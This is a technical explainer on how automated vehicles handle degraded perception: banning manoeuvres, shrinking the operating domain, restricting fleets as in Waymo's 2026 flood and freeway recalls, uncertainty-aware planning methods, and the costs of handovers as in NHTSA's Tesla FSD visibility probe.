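A car that cannot see into the lane it is about to enter has to stay out of that lane, because driving more slowly or keeping further back does not help. Restrictions like this can apply on three scales. The car can give up a single manoeuvre for the moment, such as a lane change while its rear view is poor. It can give up part of its operating domain for the rest of the trip, such as motorways or unlit streets. Or a fleet operator can keep all its vehicles off certain roads, or off the road in certain weather.

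### Ruling out one manoeuvre

Manoeuvres differ in how far and in which direction the car has to see. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is about to move into a faster motorway lane, where another vehicle is approaching from behind at 130 km/h. The other driver takes a second to react, then brakes at a moderate 3 m/s², and should end up no closer than one second behind. The other vehicle must be at least 48 metres back when the car pulls out. At 200 km/h, which is legal on parts of the German motorway network, it must be at least 184 metres back. A car whose rear sensors reach only 60 metres in heavy spray can therefore change lanes safely only if nothing is approaching faster than about 140 km/h, so it has to stay in its lane on stretches without a speed limit.

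A car needs a long, clear view ahead to pass a parked van using the oncoming lane. If it spends 40 metres in that lane at 30 km/h, the manoeuvre takes about 4.8 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 67 metres in that time, so the first car needs a clear view of about 107 metres.

Each manoeuvre is either allowed or banned, but the response as a whole is graded because the car can ban more manoeuvres as its view shortens. On the street at dusk, the car would stop passing vans once it could see less than 107 metres. Below about 70 metres, it would also stop making five-second turns across oncoming traffic. It could still drive straight ahead at 50 km/h until its view fell to 33 metres, when it would have to slow down.

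Such bans need exceptions. The cautious car designed by Hasan and colleagues may still swerve to avoid a collision. A ban can also force a car to stop. A car that may not pass the parked van has to wait behind it, possibly all night. A car that may not change lanes on a slip road has to stop where the slip road ends, beside motorway traffic. To avoid this, the car has to check its route for places where it will need the banned manoeuvre.

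### A smaller operating domain for the rest of the trip

Colwell's 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that a vehicle store a description of its operating domain and modify it during the drive to match its current capabilities. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) summarises a version that Colwell developed with colleagues. In this version, when a subsystem degrades, the vehicle enters a degraded operation mode and may drive only in a restricted operational domain, a subset of the full one. The paper's example is a sensor failure that shortens the detection range. The vehicle can no longer drive everywhere it was designed to, but it may still be able to finish its trip.

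Suppose such a failure cuts a car's forward range from 150 metres to 60. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², the stopping rule lowers the car's top speed from 123 km/h to 72. The software then removes every road on which 72 km/h would be dangerously slow, and compares the remaining roads with the car's position and planned route. The table shows how this and two other losses might change the domain.

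| What the car has lost | What the software removes from the domain | When the car is already outside |
|---|---|---|
| Forward range beyond 60 m | Speeds above 72 km/h, and most motorways | It is on a motorway |
| View to the rear left | Routes that need a merge or lane change to the left | It is on a slip road that is about to end |
| Reliable detection of people in poor light | Unlit streets after dusk | It is on an unlit street at night |

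A car that is still inside the smaller domain continues driving and changes its route if necessary. If the car is already outside, its options depend on which condition it violates. It can correct its speed by braking, and at a gentle 1 m/s², slowing from 110 to 72 km/h takes about 11 seconds and 270 metres. It can leave a motorway only at the next exit, and it cannot change the weather or the time of day.

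The standards favour ending the trip. Brettin and colleagues report that ISO 34503, the standard for describing operating domains, calls for a minimal risk manoeuvre or a handover at the border of the vehicle's domain. The ISO and SAE taxonomy allows a system to operate briefly outside its domain after a rapid change in the surroundings, such as sudden bad weather or obscured lane lines. However, a system failure that affects driving performance is grounds for a fallback. On a strict reading, the car with the failed sensor would have to stop on the hard shoulder even if there were an exit 500 metres ahead.

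An older blog post, *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures*, argues for driving on to the exit after a failure. If the failure made the car 100 times less safe than usual, driving a quarter of a mile would carry as much risk as 25 miles of ordinary driving, which people accept every day. The factor of 100 is an assumption, but whatever the factor, the risk grows with the distance driven after the failure. If such failures occurred once every 1,000 miles, driving a quarter of a mile after each one would raise the car's total risk by 2.5%, while driving another ten miles to finish the trip would double it.

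Colwell designed the concept for system failures, but the software can restrict the domain in the same way when fog shortens the detection range and nothing has failed. As with the stopping rule, the software needs a distance rather than a confidence score alone, and it should receive it early. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring the operating domain to identify approaching limits and trigger degraded driving before normal driving becomes unsafe. On a motorway, a warning two minutes earlier may let the car take an exit it would otherwise have passed.

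Keeping the restriction until the end of the trip usually has little downside, because a car that has left the motorway gains little by returning ten minutes later. It also stops the route from changing every time the signal crosses a threshold.

*Methods and Systems for Improving Permissiveness* (Koopman, 2021), a patent application, divides the operating domain into smaller parts called micro-ODDs, each with its own safety envelope. This lets a car drive less cautiously where conditions are good, for example by going faster on a dry road than on an icy one. Engineers could also withdraw one part of the domain and keep the rest. However, the developer needs evidence for each micro-ODD in which the car may drive, which is difficult when there are many. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light, four types of road and four sensor states make 240 combinations.

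### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi was driving on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit in San Antonio, Texas, when it detected flood water that might be too deep to drive through. The car slowed down but continued into the water, which was impassable. Nobody was hurt, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

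Waymo reported the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It wrote that on faster roads its vehicles "may slow but not stop" when they detect a lane that may be impassable. The vehicles therefore detected a possible danger and made a graded response, but a vehicle that only slows can still enter water too deep to drive through.

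The car would have had to recognise the danger early to stop in time. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs about 71 metres to stop from 64 km/h, compared with 32 metres from 40 km/h. The longer stopping distance might help to explain why the defect concerned faster roads, but Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

On the day of the event, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. None had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owned them all and had applied the interim remedy to every one on 20 April.

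The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA wrote to Waymo on 11 May. In that letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required an amended report describing the remedy. Neither document gives a date for the remedy. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Traffic Technology Today that it was working on additional software safeguards. Until those were ready, the recall changed where and when the cars drove but not how they responded to water, so a car that met a flood outside the excluded times and places could have made the same mistake.

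The restrictions also interrupted service. In May, Waymo had not yet resumed operations in San Antonio and expected to do so after reviewing its flood monitoring, Electrek (2026) reported.

### Closed freeway lanes

That spring, Waymo also restricted driving on freeways (motorways) because its cars kept entering construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first two groups of events in the table below. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, they drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

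| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo or the state restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installed new software on all affected vehicles | It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
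| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that can drive on freeways without a person on board. Waymo restricted a whole class of road, whereas after the flood it had excluded only certain roads at certain times. The new software recognised construction zones better and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also included a graded response, in which the car slows when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

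Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter such zones. Brettin and colleagues warn that if a vehicle relies on remote help outside its operating domain and the radio link fails, the automated system may be unable to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre in conditions it was not designed for. They therefore propose that a remotely supported vehicle drive only where it can still reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

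The June remedy did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports incidents in the autumn, none of which caused a collision or injury. Within days of the 6 November update, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an imminent hazard to the public and changed the company's permit. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo stopped freeway trips in every market, although the order applied only to California. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, it still had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim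 one.

### Why a fleet needs a forecast

A car can decide how to drive using its own sensors, because the decision concerns at most the next few hundred metres. A fleet restriction may cover roads that none of the operator's cars are observing at the time. To close a road to its cars before a flood, for example, the operator has to know that the road is likely to flood.

The forecast also has to come early enough for the operator to clear a district of robotaxis without cutting trips short, which takes as long as the longest trip still under way. If clearing takes 30 minutes and roads there can flood 20 minutes after heavy rain begins, the operator has to act at least 10 minutes before the rain.

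| Restriction | Information it needs | How fast it takes effect | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manoeuvre, now | Detection that the view is too short | Within a second | A delay, or a stop if there is no other way forward |
| Smaller domain for the trip | Estimate of remaining capability, plus a map and route | Seconds to slow down, minutes to leave a motorway | One trip that takes longer or ends early |
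| Smaller domain for the fleet | Forecast, or reports from other vehicles | Before the hazard if the forecast is right, otherwise hours or days after the first event | Every affected trip, including those that would have gone well |

The better an operator can forecast hazards, the more narrowly it can restrict its fleet. Weather forecasts and maps of low-lying roads let it exclude some roads for some hours, though many of those roads will stay dry. But a burst water main can flood a road without warning. Closure schedules help with planned roadworks, but not with cones that a crew sets out at short notice or with a police roadblock. If an operator cannot tell which freeways will have closed lanes and cannot rely on its cars to recognise the closures, the safe choice is to avoid all freeways.

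A report from one car can also help predict mistakes by the others, because all the cars run similar software and are likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Five of the Phoenix events happened on a single day, eight days after the first, and all seven Bay Area cars entered closed lanes on one day. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix events on 20 April and responded to the Bay Area events the day after they happened. An automatic rule that closed a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car entered a construction zone might have prevented some of the repeats, but only if that car, or someone monitoring it, recognised what had happened.

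Fleet restrictions can last much longer than the hazard. After the Bay Area events, 37 days passed before Waymo began to return to freeways. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* suggested that Waymo could lose riders during a long absence because trips would take longer. A 20-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes at 100 km/h on a freeway and 30 minutes at an average of 40 km/h on city streets. The street route also takes the car past more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, so leaving the freeway replaces some risks with others.

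## Planning with the uncertainty taken into account

Lower speeds, longer gaps and banned manoeuvres are limits imposed on the planner, which still looks for the best path within them as if perception were exact. Engineers can instead pass the uncertainty to the planner, which then weighs it separately for each path.

Suppose the car on the street at dusk approaches a man unloading a parked van. Oncoming traffic limits the gap it can leave him to 1.5 metres, and thin fog has made its measurement of his position less precise. A rule outside the planner might cap the speed at 40 km/h along the whole street, or ban passing vans until the fog lifts. A planner that receives the position error can compare three options at this spot: pass now, slow down and measure his position again from closer up, or wait until the oncoming lane is free. If the lane will be free in only three seconds, waiting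 is probably best. Fifty metres further on, where nobody is near the road, the same error need not change the car's path.

Keeping the stopping rule outside the planner has advantages too. Engineers can test the rule without the planner, and it still limits the car's speed if the planner's software contains a mistake. A lower speed also gives some protection to people the perception system has missed. A car can use both approaches, with the stopping rule setting the top speed and the planner choosing among paths that stay within it.

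Most of the planners in this section use model predictive control. Several times a second, the software computes the best sequence of steering and braking commands for the next few seconds, subject to limits such as maximum braking. The car carries out only the first command, and the software then repeats the computation with new measurements.

### Uncertainty as a cost: the SOTIF-entropy system

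Peng, Li and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind in *SOTIF Entropy*. SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448. The system's planner puts a penalty zone around every object, and the penalty increases as a path gets closer to the object. A person gets a larger zone than a traffic cone because a person may step sideways.

The system also takes doubt about the object's class into account. Five copies of a detector examine each camera image, and the software averages their probabilities *p* for each of 11 classes. It then adds up the entropy over the classes:

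*E* = −Σ [*p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)].

The software raises the result by 10% for each copy that did not detect the object, and then chooses the zone.

| Entropy | Penalty zone | Characteristic length and width |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | The zone for the detected class | 15 m by 1.5 m for a person, 8 m by 0.5 m for a cone |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | The zone for a person, whatever the class | 15 m by 1.5 m |
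| 1.6 and above | An enlarged zone for a person | 23 m by 2.5 m |

Peng and colleagues filmed a person dressed as a road sweeper, whose striped uniform could make the detector misclassify him as a traffic cone when he bent or squatted. They fed the detections into a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which real control hardware exchanges signals with a simulated vehicle in real time. The simulated car approached the sweeper at 15 m/s (54 km/h). For comparison, they also ran a planner that received only the class label.

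In one case, the label changed from person to cone, and the comparison planner began to steer around the sweeper but then returned to the middle of the lane. In another, the label was wrong from the start, and the comparison planner did not steer around him at all. The entropy was high in both cases, and the planner that received it completed the manoeuvre each time. When the detector recognised a person but the entropy was high, this planner moved out earlier and further than the comparison planner. When the entropy was low, the two planners drove similarly.

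These four cases all come from one scenario, in which the detector was mostly unsure and the planner could respond to that uncertainty. In one video frame, only one of the detector's five copies picked up the sweeper, as a cone, and the entropy was still high. If none had, the planner would not have put a penalty zone around him. On a separate set of about 4,000 objects in difficult images, the false-alarm rate for high uncertainty was 10.8%, and each false alarm would make the car swerve wider than necessary. Peng and colleagues had not yet tested the system on the road. They also chose the zone sizes by hand, so the sizes do not correspond to any particular probability of a collision.

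### Limits on collision probability

A chance constraint limits the probability that something goes wrong. The planner may use a path only if the probability of a collision stays below a value δ that the designers choose. To apply the limit, the software uses the distribution of the position error to find the distance that the error exceeds with probability δ, then keeps the path at least that far from the object's measured edge.

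If the errors are normally distributed and only errors towards the car matter, the margin for a given risk is a fixed number of standard deviations, 3.09 for a risk of 1 in 1,000.

| Accepted risk | Margin with a standard deviation of 0.3 m | Margin with a standard deviation of 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 m | 1.9 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 m | 2.2 m |
| 1 in a million | 1.4 m | 2.9 m |

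Suppose the fog has doubled the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.6 metres. In clear air, at an accepted risk of 1 in 1,000, the car needed 0.9 metres to pass the man and had 1.5. In the fog it needs 1.9 metres, so it has to wait or slow down. Slowing down helps only if further measurements bring the standard deviation below about 0.49 metres. Averaging two measurements would bring it to 0.42 metres if their errors were independent, which is doubtful in fog.

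*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that receives several possible futures for each nearby vehicle, such as driving straight on or turning right. For each future and time step, the planner keeps the car out of an ellipse of the other vehicle's likely positions, enlarged by the dimensions of both vehicles. It computes a separate plan for each future, but all the plans begin with the same command because it is not yet clear which future will occur.

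Shah and colleagues describe this zone as the smallest that meets the chosen risk, but it is larger than necessary. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the ellipse extends 3.7 standard deviations, because errors in every direction count toward that risk, including those away from the car. If the errors are normally distributed, the actual risk at the ellipse's edge is at most about 1 in 10,000.

The team tested the planner in nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic, with three sources of predictions. Trajectron++ and HAICU are neural networks with nearly the same design, but HAICU can also use uncertainty about an object's class. The third source assumes that every vehicle keeps its speed and direction, with a small, fixed uncertainty. The table gives the results when the planner looked eight seconds ahead.

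| Source of predictions | Progress compared with a human expert | Time to collision | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 | 1.2 s | 0.55 |
| HAICU | 0.68 | 2.5 s | 0.79 |
| Constant speed | 0.77 | 1.7 s | 0.72 |

HAICU's predicted positions were less accurate than those of Trajectron++, but its probability distributions fitted the outcomes better. Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the distribution matters more for such a planner than the accuracy of the predicted positions. The constant-speed model is an exception, because it scored higher than Trajectron++ even though its distribution fitted the outcomes far worse than either network's. The nuPlan data also contain no class probabilities, so the test does not show how much they would help a planner.

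The team also varied the width of the distributions. With HAICU, the score was 0.73 with the original covariance (the squared spread), 0.77 with a third of it and 0.64 with five times as much. The small gain from the narrower distribution is within the margin of error. Widening the distribution made the car more cautious but did not increase the time to collision, which was 3.2 seconds with the original covariance and 2.0 seconds at the widest setting, although these figures are also imprecise. With Trajectron++, the score stayed between 0.43 and 0.58 at every width. In one scene, that network did not predict that a vehicle behind might turn right, so its ellipses were in the wrong place, an error that widening them does little to correct.

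### Risk over many steps

Shah and colleagues' limit applies separately to each vehicle and each time step, so the risk over a whole manoeuvre can be much larger. If passing the man takes two seconds and the planner checks the margin ten times a second, a 1 in 1,000 risk at each of the 20 steps can add up to 2%. To keep the total at 1 in 1,000, the planner can limit the risk at each step to 1 in 20,000. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, that raises the margin from 0.9 to about 1.2 metres.

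This split is safe but may be too cautious. If the man stands still and the error in his position stays the same throughout, the 20 steps share a single risk. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on the collision risk of a whole path. Checking that limit directly takes too much computation to do while driving, so the paper's planner instead enlarges each obstacle by a distance that the position error rarely exceeds. One enlargement covers the whole path for a stationary obstacle, but a moving obstacle needs a new margin at each step.

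Risk also adds up over many trips. If a delivery car passed people this closely 200 times a day and used the full allowance of 1 in 1,000 each time, it would hit someone about every five days. Designers therefore have to set a much smaller allowance, and the normal distribution is as unreliable for such small risks as it was for following distances.

### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded errors and does not assume that they follow a normal distribution. The basic version has four steps:

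1. Engineers collect *N* cases in which they know the true position, for example from a more accurate reference sensor.
2. They measure how far perception was off in each case.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. They take the error at rank (*N* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 cases and an accepted risk of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. A new error exceeds it with a probability of at most 5% if the new case comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, engineers need at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error. With fewer cases, the method gives no finite margin.

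The 5% is also an average over all conditions. If four-fifths of the cases come from clear evenings and the rest from fog, the margin could fail 1% of the time on clear evenings and 21% of the time in fog, and the average would still be 5%. Engineers can calibrate separately for fog if they have enough foggy cases.

*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) places a band of possible values around the car's predicted state. The planner must keep a safe following distance and obey the speed limits for every value in the band. Accepting a lower error rate widens the band and leaves the planner less freedom. The safety guarantee holds only if some sequence of commands meets all these limits, so in a difficult situation the car may have no plan that the guarantee covers.

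*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows how quickly the need for data grows. In its simulated test, a car drove through an intersection with four pedestrians, planning twice a second and up to five seconds ahead. The researchers accepted a total risk of 5% and divided it among 30 steps, which leaves 1 in 600 for each step and requires at least 599 recorded cases. The drive had 60 steps, but the researchers had too few recordings to divide the risk that finely. Over all 60 steps, the same margins guarantee only that the total risk is at most 10%. The researchers also let the planner break the distance limit with a large penalty, because its model of the car did not match the simulated car exactly.

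Engineers can avoid dividing the risk by treating the largest error in a whole manoeuvre as a single data point. They can also apply the method to the car's own movement. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) compares a simplified vehicle model's predicted trajectories with the true ones and tightens the planner's limits according to the difference. This method also relies on recorded cases that are independent and come from the same distribution.

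### Barrier functions and ATOM-CBF

A control barrier function is a quantity *h* that is zero or positive as long as the vehicle is safe. A safety filter built on it changes the planner's commands as little as possible while keeping *h* from falling below zero. The filter requires

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*κh*,

which means that the closer the vehicle is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. Suppose *h* is the distance to a stationary obstacle minus 5 metres, and *κ* is 0.5 per second. At 25 metres, *h* is 20 and the car may approach at 10 m/s. At 15 metres it may approach at 5 m/s, and at 7 metres at 1 m/s, so it never comes closer than 5 metres.

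This works only if the measured distance is right. If the car may be up to *ε* metres closer than measured, the filter in this example has to subtract *ε* from *h*. If *ε* is 4 metres, the speed allowed at a measured distance of 25 metres falls from 10 to 8 m/s. The car is then provably safe as long as the error never exceeds *ε*, but a fixed *ε* can be much too small for unfamiliar input.

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, make the margin *ε* depend on the uncertainty of each sensor reading. They take readings similar to the training data, divide the actual error in each by the uncertainty the software reported, and keep the largest ratio. While the vehicle is driving, the margin is this ratio times the current uncertainty. If the largest ratio is 2 metres per unit, a familiar reading with an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a margin of 1 metre, and an unfamiliar one with an uncertainty of 3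 gives 6 metres. In the example above, these margins would allow speeds of 9.5 m/s and 7 m/s.

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated small racing car with lidar. The car's perception network was trained on small round obstacles, but the test used much larger squares, triangles and stars. They compared a standard filter with two versions of ATOM-CBF. One used SCOD, a method that derives an uncertainty score from a single trained network, and the other used the disagreement among five networks. They tested each filter in 1,000 runs.

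| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with five networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The five networks were slightly better at distinguishing unfamiliar readings from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.997 compared with 0.956 for SCOD. But their uncertainty often rose at least tenfold on the new obstacles, compared with about 2.5 times for SCOD, so the margin became too large for the car to move. As with the speed rules, a signal that is good at detecting unfamiliar inputs can be a poor basis for a graded response.

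The experiments had no collisions, but the proof does not guarantee that result. In the SCOD version, the true distance was within the calculated error range only 21% of the time, so the proof's condition usually failed. Even with no collisions in 1,000 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

Yun and Azizan also had to leave out calibration readings with unusual uncertainty scores. Some of these had very low uncertainty but considerable error, which makes the ratio of error to uncertainty very large. With all the readings included, only 28.3% of the SCOD runs reached the goal and the rest got stuck. Excluding the unusual readings makes the filter usable, but it removes the cases in which the network's uncertainty was low despite a considerable error.

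In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to avoid a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated dense fog. The robot collided with the cube in 97 of 100 runs with the standard filter and in none with either version of ATOM-CBF. It had no goal to reach in this test, so a filter that kept it still would also have avoided every collision. Both experiments had a single stationary obstacle, and the perception network always reported one, so neither tested a missed detection.

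### The frozen vehicle

A vehicle freezes when its margins rule out every useful movement, as happened in the narrow passage beside the oncoming queue and with the small racing car. The two versions of ATOM-CBF look equally good if only collision rates are compared, but one completed nearly three times as many runs as the other. The standard filter, which was not cautious enough, also got stuck in 18.4% of runs.

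Looking further ahead makes freezing more likely because predictions get worse with time. In Shah and colleagues' nuPlan test, even the best of five predictions was off by an average of 9 to 12 metres after eight seconds. A planner that had to avoid every place where another vehicle might be by then could treat a whole city street as blocked. Planning separately for different futures reduces the problem. The car can start moving if it has a safe continuation for each future, then choose between them when it detects what the other vehicle does.

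Better information also helps, but not every uncertainty is worth resolving. Chen and colleagues' software samples possible true positions of the obstacles, plans a path for each sample, and compares its planning cost with that of the cautious path. The software uses the average reduction in cost to estimate the value of better information. If the reduction is large enough and an answer can arrive in time, the car uses a larger AI model on a remote server to interpret the scene.

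On a simulated route of about 110 metres, with seven vehicles and four objects of unfamiliar types, the car took 25.9 seconds when it treated every unfamiliar object as an obstacle. Querying the server every five seconds reduced this to 24.1 seconds with four requests, and querying it selectively reduced it to 22.4 seconds with two. If no usable answer arrives in time, the car keeps its own cautious plan. The system depends on the car detecting that an object is unfamiliar. In a separate test with object types absent from the training data, 39% of the detections of these objects were overconfident, so the software would not have flagged them as unfamiliar.

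Many planners avoid freezing by penalizing violations of the safety limit, so the car may exceed it when no other solution exists. ATOM-CBF and the planner in the intersection test both do this. The car then always has a command to carry out, but the guarantee no longer covers situations where the car exceeds the limit, which are usually the most difficult ones.

### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

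A planner can also prepare for a complete failure of perception. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a method that ensures the vehicle can always reach safety without its perception network. For example, a car would drive onto a railway crossing only if it could still clear the rails after losing its cameras, by relying on measurements such as wheel speed.

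The engineers define a recovery set, the states in which the vehicle stays safe without the network. They also choose the largest perception error that normal driving can tolerate. At every step, the software computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command. The fallback plan may use only the sensors that remain reliable, and it must end in the recovery set for every position error within the tolerance and every expected disturbance, such as wind. If the monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle follows the most recent fallback plan.

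Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a road without landing on it. The drone kept a landing place on the near side within reach as it approached. It slowed down and crossed only when it had a plan that could end on the far side. With a comparison planner that looked for a fallback only after vision had failed, the drone landed on the road. The slowing is an unusual graded response because it depends on where the vehicle could still go if perception failed, rather than on how uncertain perception is at that moment.

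The proof requires the monitor to raise the alarm no later than the moment when the error first exceeds the tolerance. The team therefore calibrated the monitor with a form of conformal prediction, using the warning score at that moment in each recorded run. Because each run contributes only one such moment, the engineers do not have to divide the risk among time steps. The probability of a missed alarm, if such an error occurs, is at most

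δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + *D*,

where *n* is the number of recorded failures and *D* measures how much the conditions at the failure differ from those in the recordings, from 0 (identical) to 1. With δ = 4% and 99 recorded failures, the limit is 5% if conditions are unchanged. The quality of the warning score does not affect this limit, but a poor score leads to more false alarms.

The researchers tested the whole system on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, calibrated the monitor on 100 runs that included rain, snow and darkness, and tested it on 900 more. The fallback was to brake to a stop. With an accepted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of its stops prevented it from leaving the runway, and the rest were unnecessary.

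This approach is hard to transfer to roads because of the recovery set. A landed drone and an aircraft stopped on an empty runway are safe without vision, but a car stopped in a live lane depends on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. A hard shoulder would be a better recovery set, but the car would have to reach it without its main sensors.

The guarantee also weakens when conditions change. If *D* is 0.2, the limit on missed alarms in the example rises from 5% to 25%. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers cannot determine *D* closely without further assumptions. Their test avoided the problem by drawing the weather for calibration and testing from the same distribution. Yun and Azizan do not claim a statistical guarantee for unfamiliar input, because conformal prediction requires new data to resemble the calibration data.

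The planner can cause such a change. If a car starts leaving pedestrians more room, more of them may step in front of it, and their movements will no longer match the recordings. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) deals with conformal prediction for agents that interact in this way.

Sinha and colleagues' method provides no way to return to normal driving after an alarm, because their analysis covers only the first failure in a run. A passing shower that triggered an alarm would end the trip unless engineers added a separate rule for resuming it.

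## What handing over and stopping cost

A car that stops in a live lane depends on the drivers behind it to avoid hitting it, and a person who takes the wheel needs time to drive well again. A graded response is worth making only where it is safer than both stopping and handing over.

### How long a person needs

UN Regulation No. 157 gives the driver at least 10 seconds between the request to take over and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has failed severely. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds.

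Some drivers need far longer than others to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers resume control in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening. The quickest needed about 2 seconds and the slowest about 26. Drivers responded more slowly, and their response times varied more, when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been monitoring the system.

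*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that people took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, and faster if they had already taken over once in the same experiment. This last effect suggests that real drivers, who may go months without a request, are slower than the experiments indicate.

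Drivers need time to steer steadily after they take back the wheel. In *Transition to Manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a simulator and found that people took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time.

The benefit of a handover depends on why perception is poor. If mud covers a camera, a person looking through a clean windscreen sees much better than the system. In fog or low sun, the person sees badly too, and takes over without knowing where the surrounding vehicles are. People still have some advantages in those conditions, such as understanding why somebody is standing in the road and waving.

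If nobody responds, the car stops, which carries a different risk. Karakaya (2024), in *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, ran four studies on the period when an automated car is bringing itself to a halt. Drivers often wanted a different manoeuvre from the one the car was carrying out, and this was the main reason they intervened. A driver may therefore take the wheel partway through a stop, possibly to change lanes without checking the next one. Karakaya found that the collision risk falls under certain conditions, for example when the car helps the driver decide by giving information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

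### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

The best-documented real-world failures of takeover warnings come from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates using only cameras, while the driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and added a perception monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, to detect when camera visibility becomes too poor.

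NHTSA opened investigation PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By March 2026 the agency had narrowed this to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. A Tesla Model Y driving on FSD in sun glare struck and killed a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident. Her daughter sued, and the parties settled on undisclosed terms, according to *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

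The investigators had identified nine crashes when they closed the first phase on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), states that in the crashes reviewed the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The glare or dust that should have triggered the alert also hid the obstacle.

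Suppose a supervising driver gets a late alert while travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary car. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to understand the alert and press the brake, then brakes at 5 m/s².

| Alert before impact, at constant speed | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 28 m | Hits the car at 100 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 56 m | Hits it at 91 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 83 m | Hits it at 68 km/h |
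| 4 seconds | 111 m | Hits it at 32 km/h |
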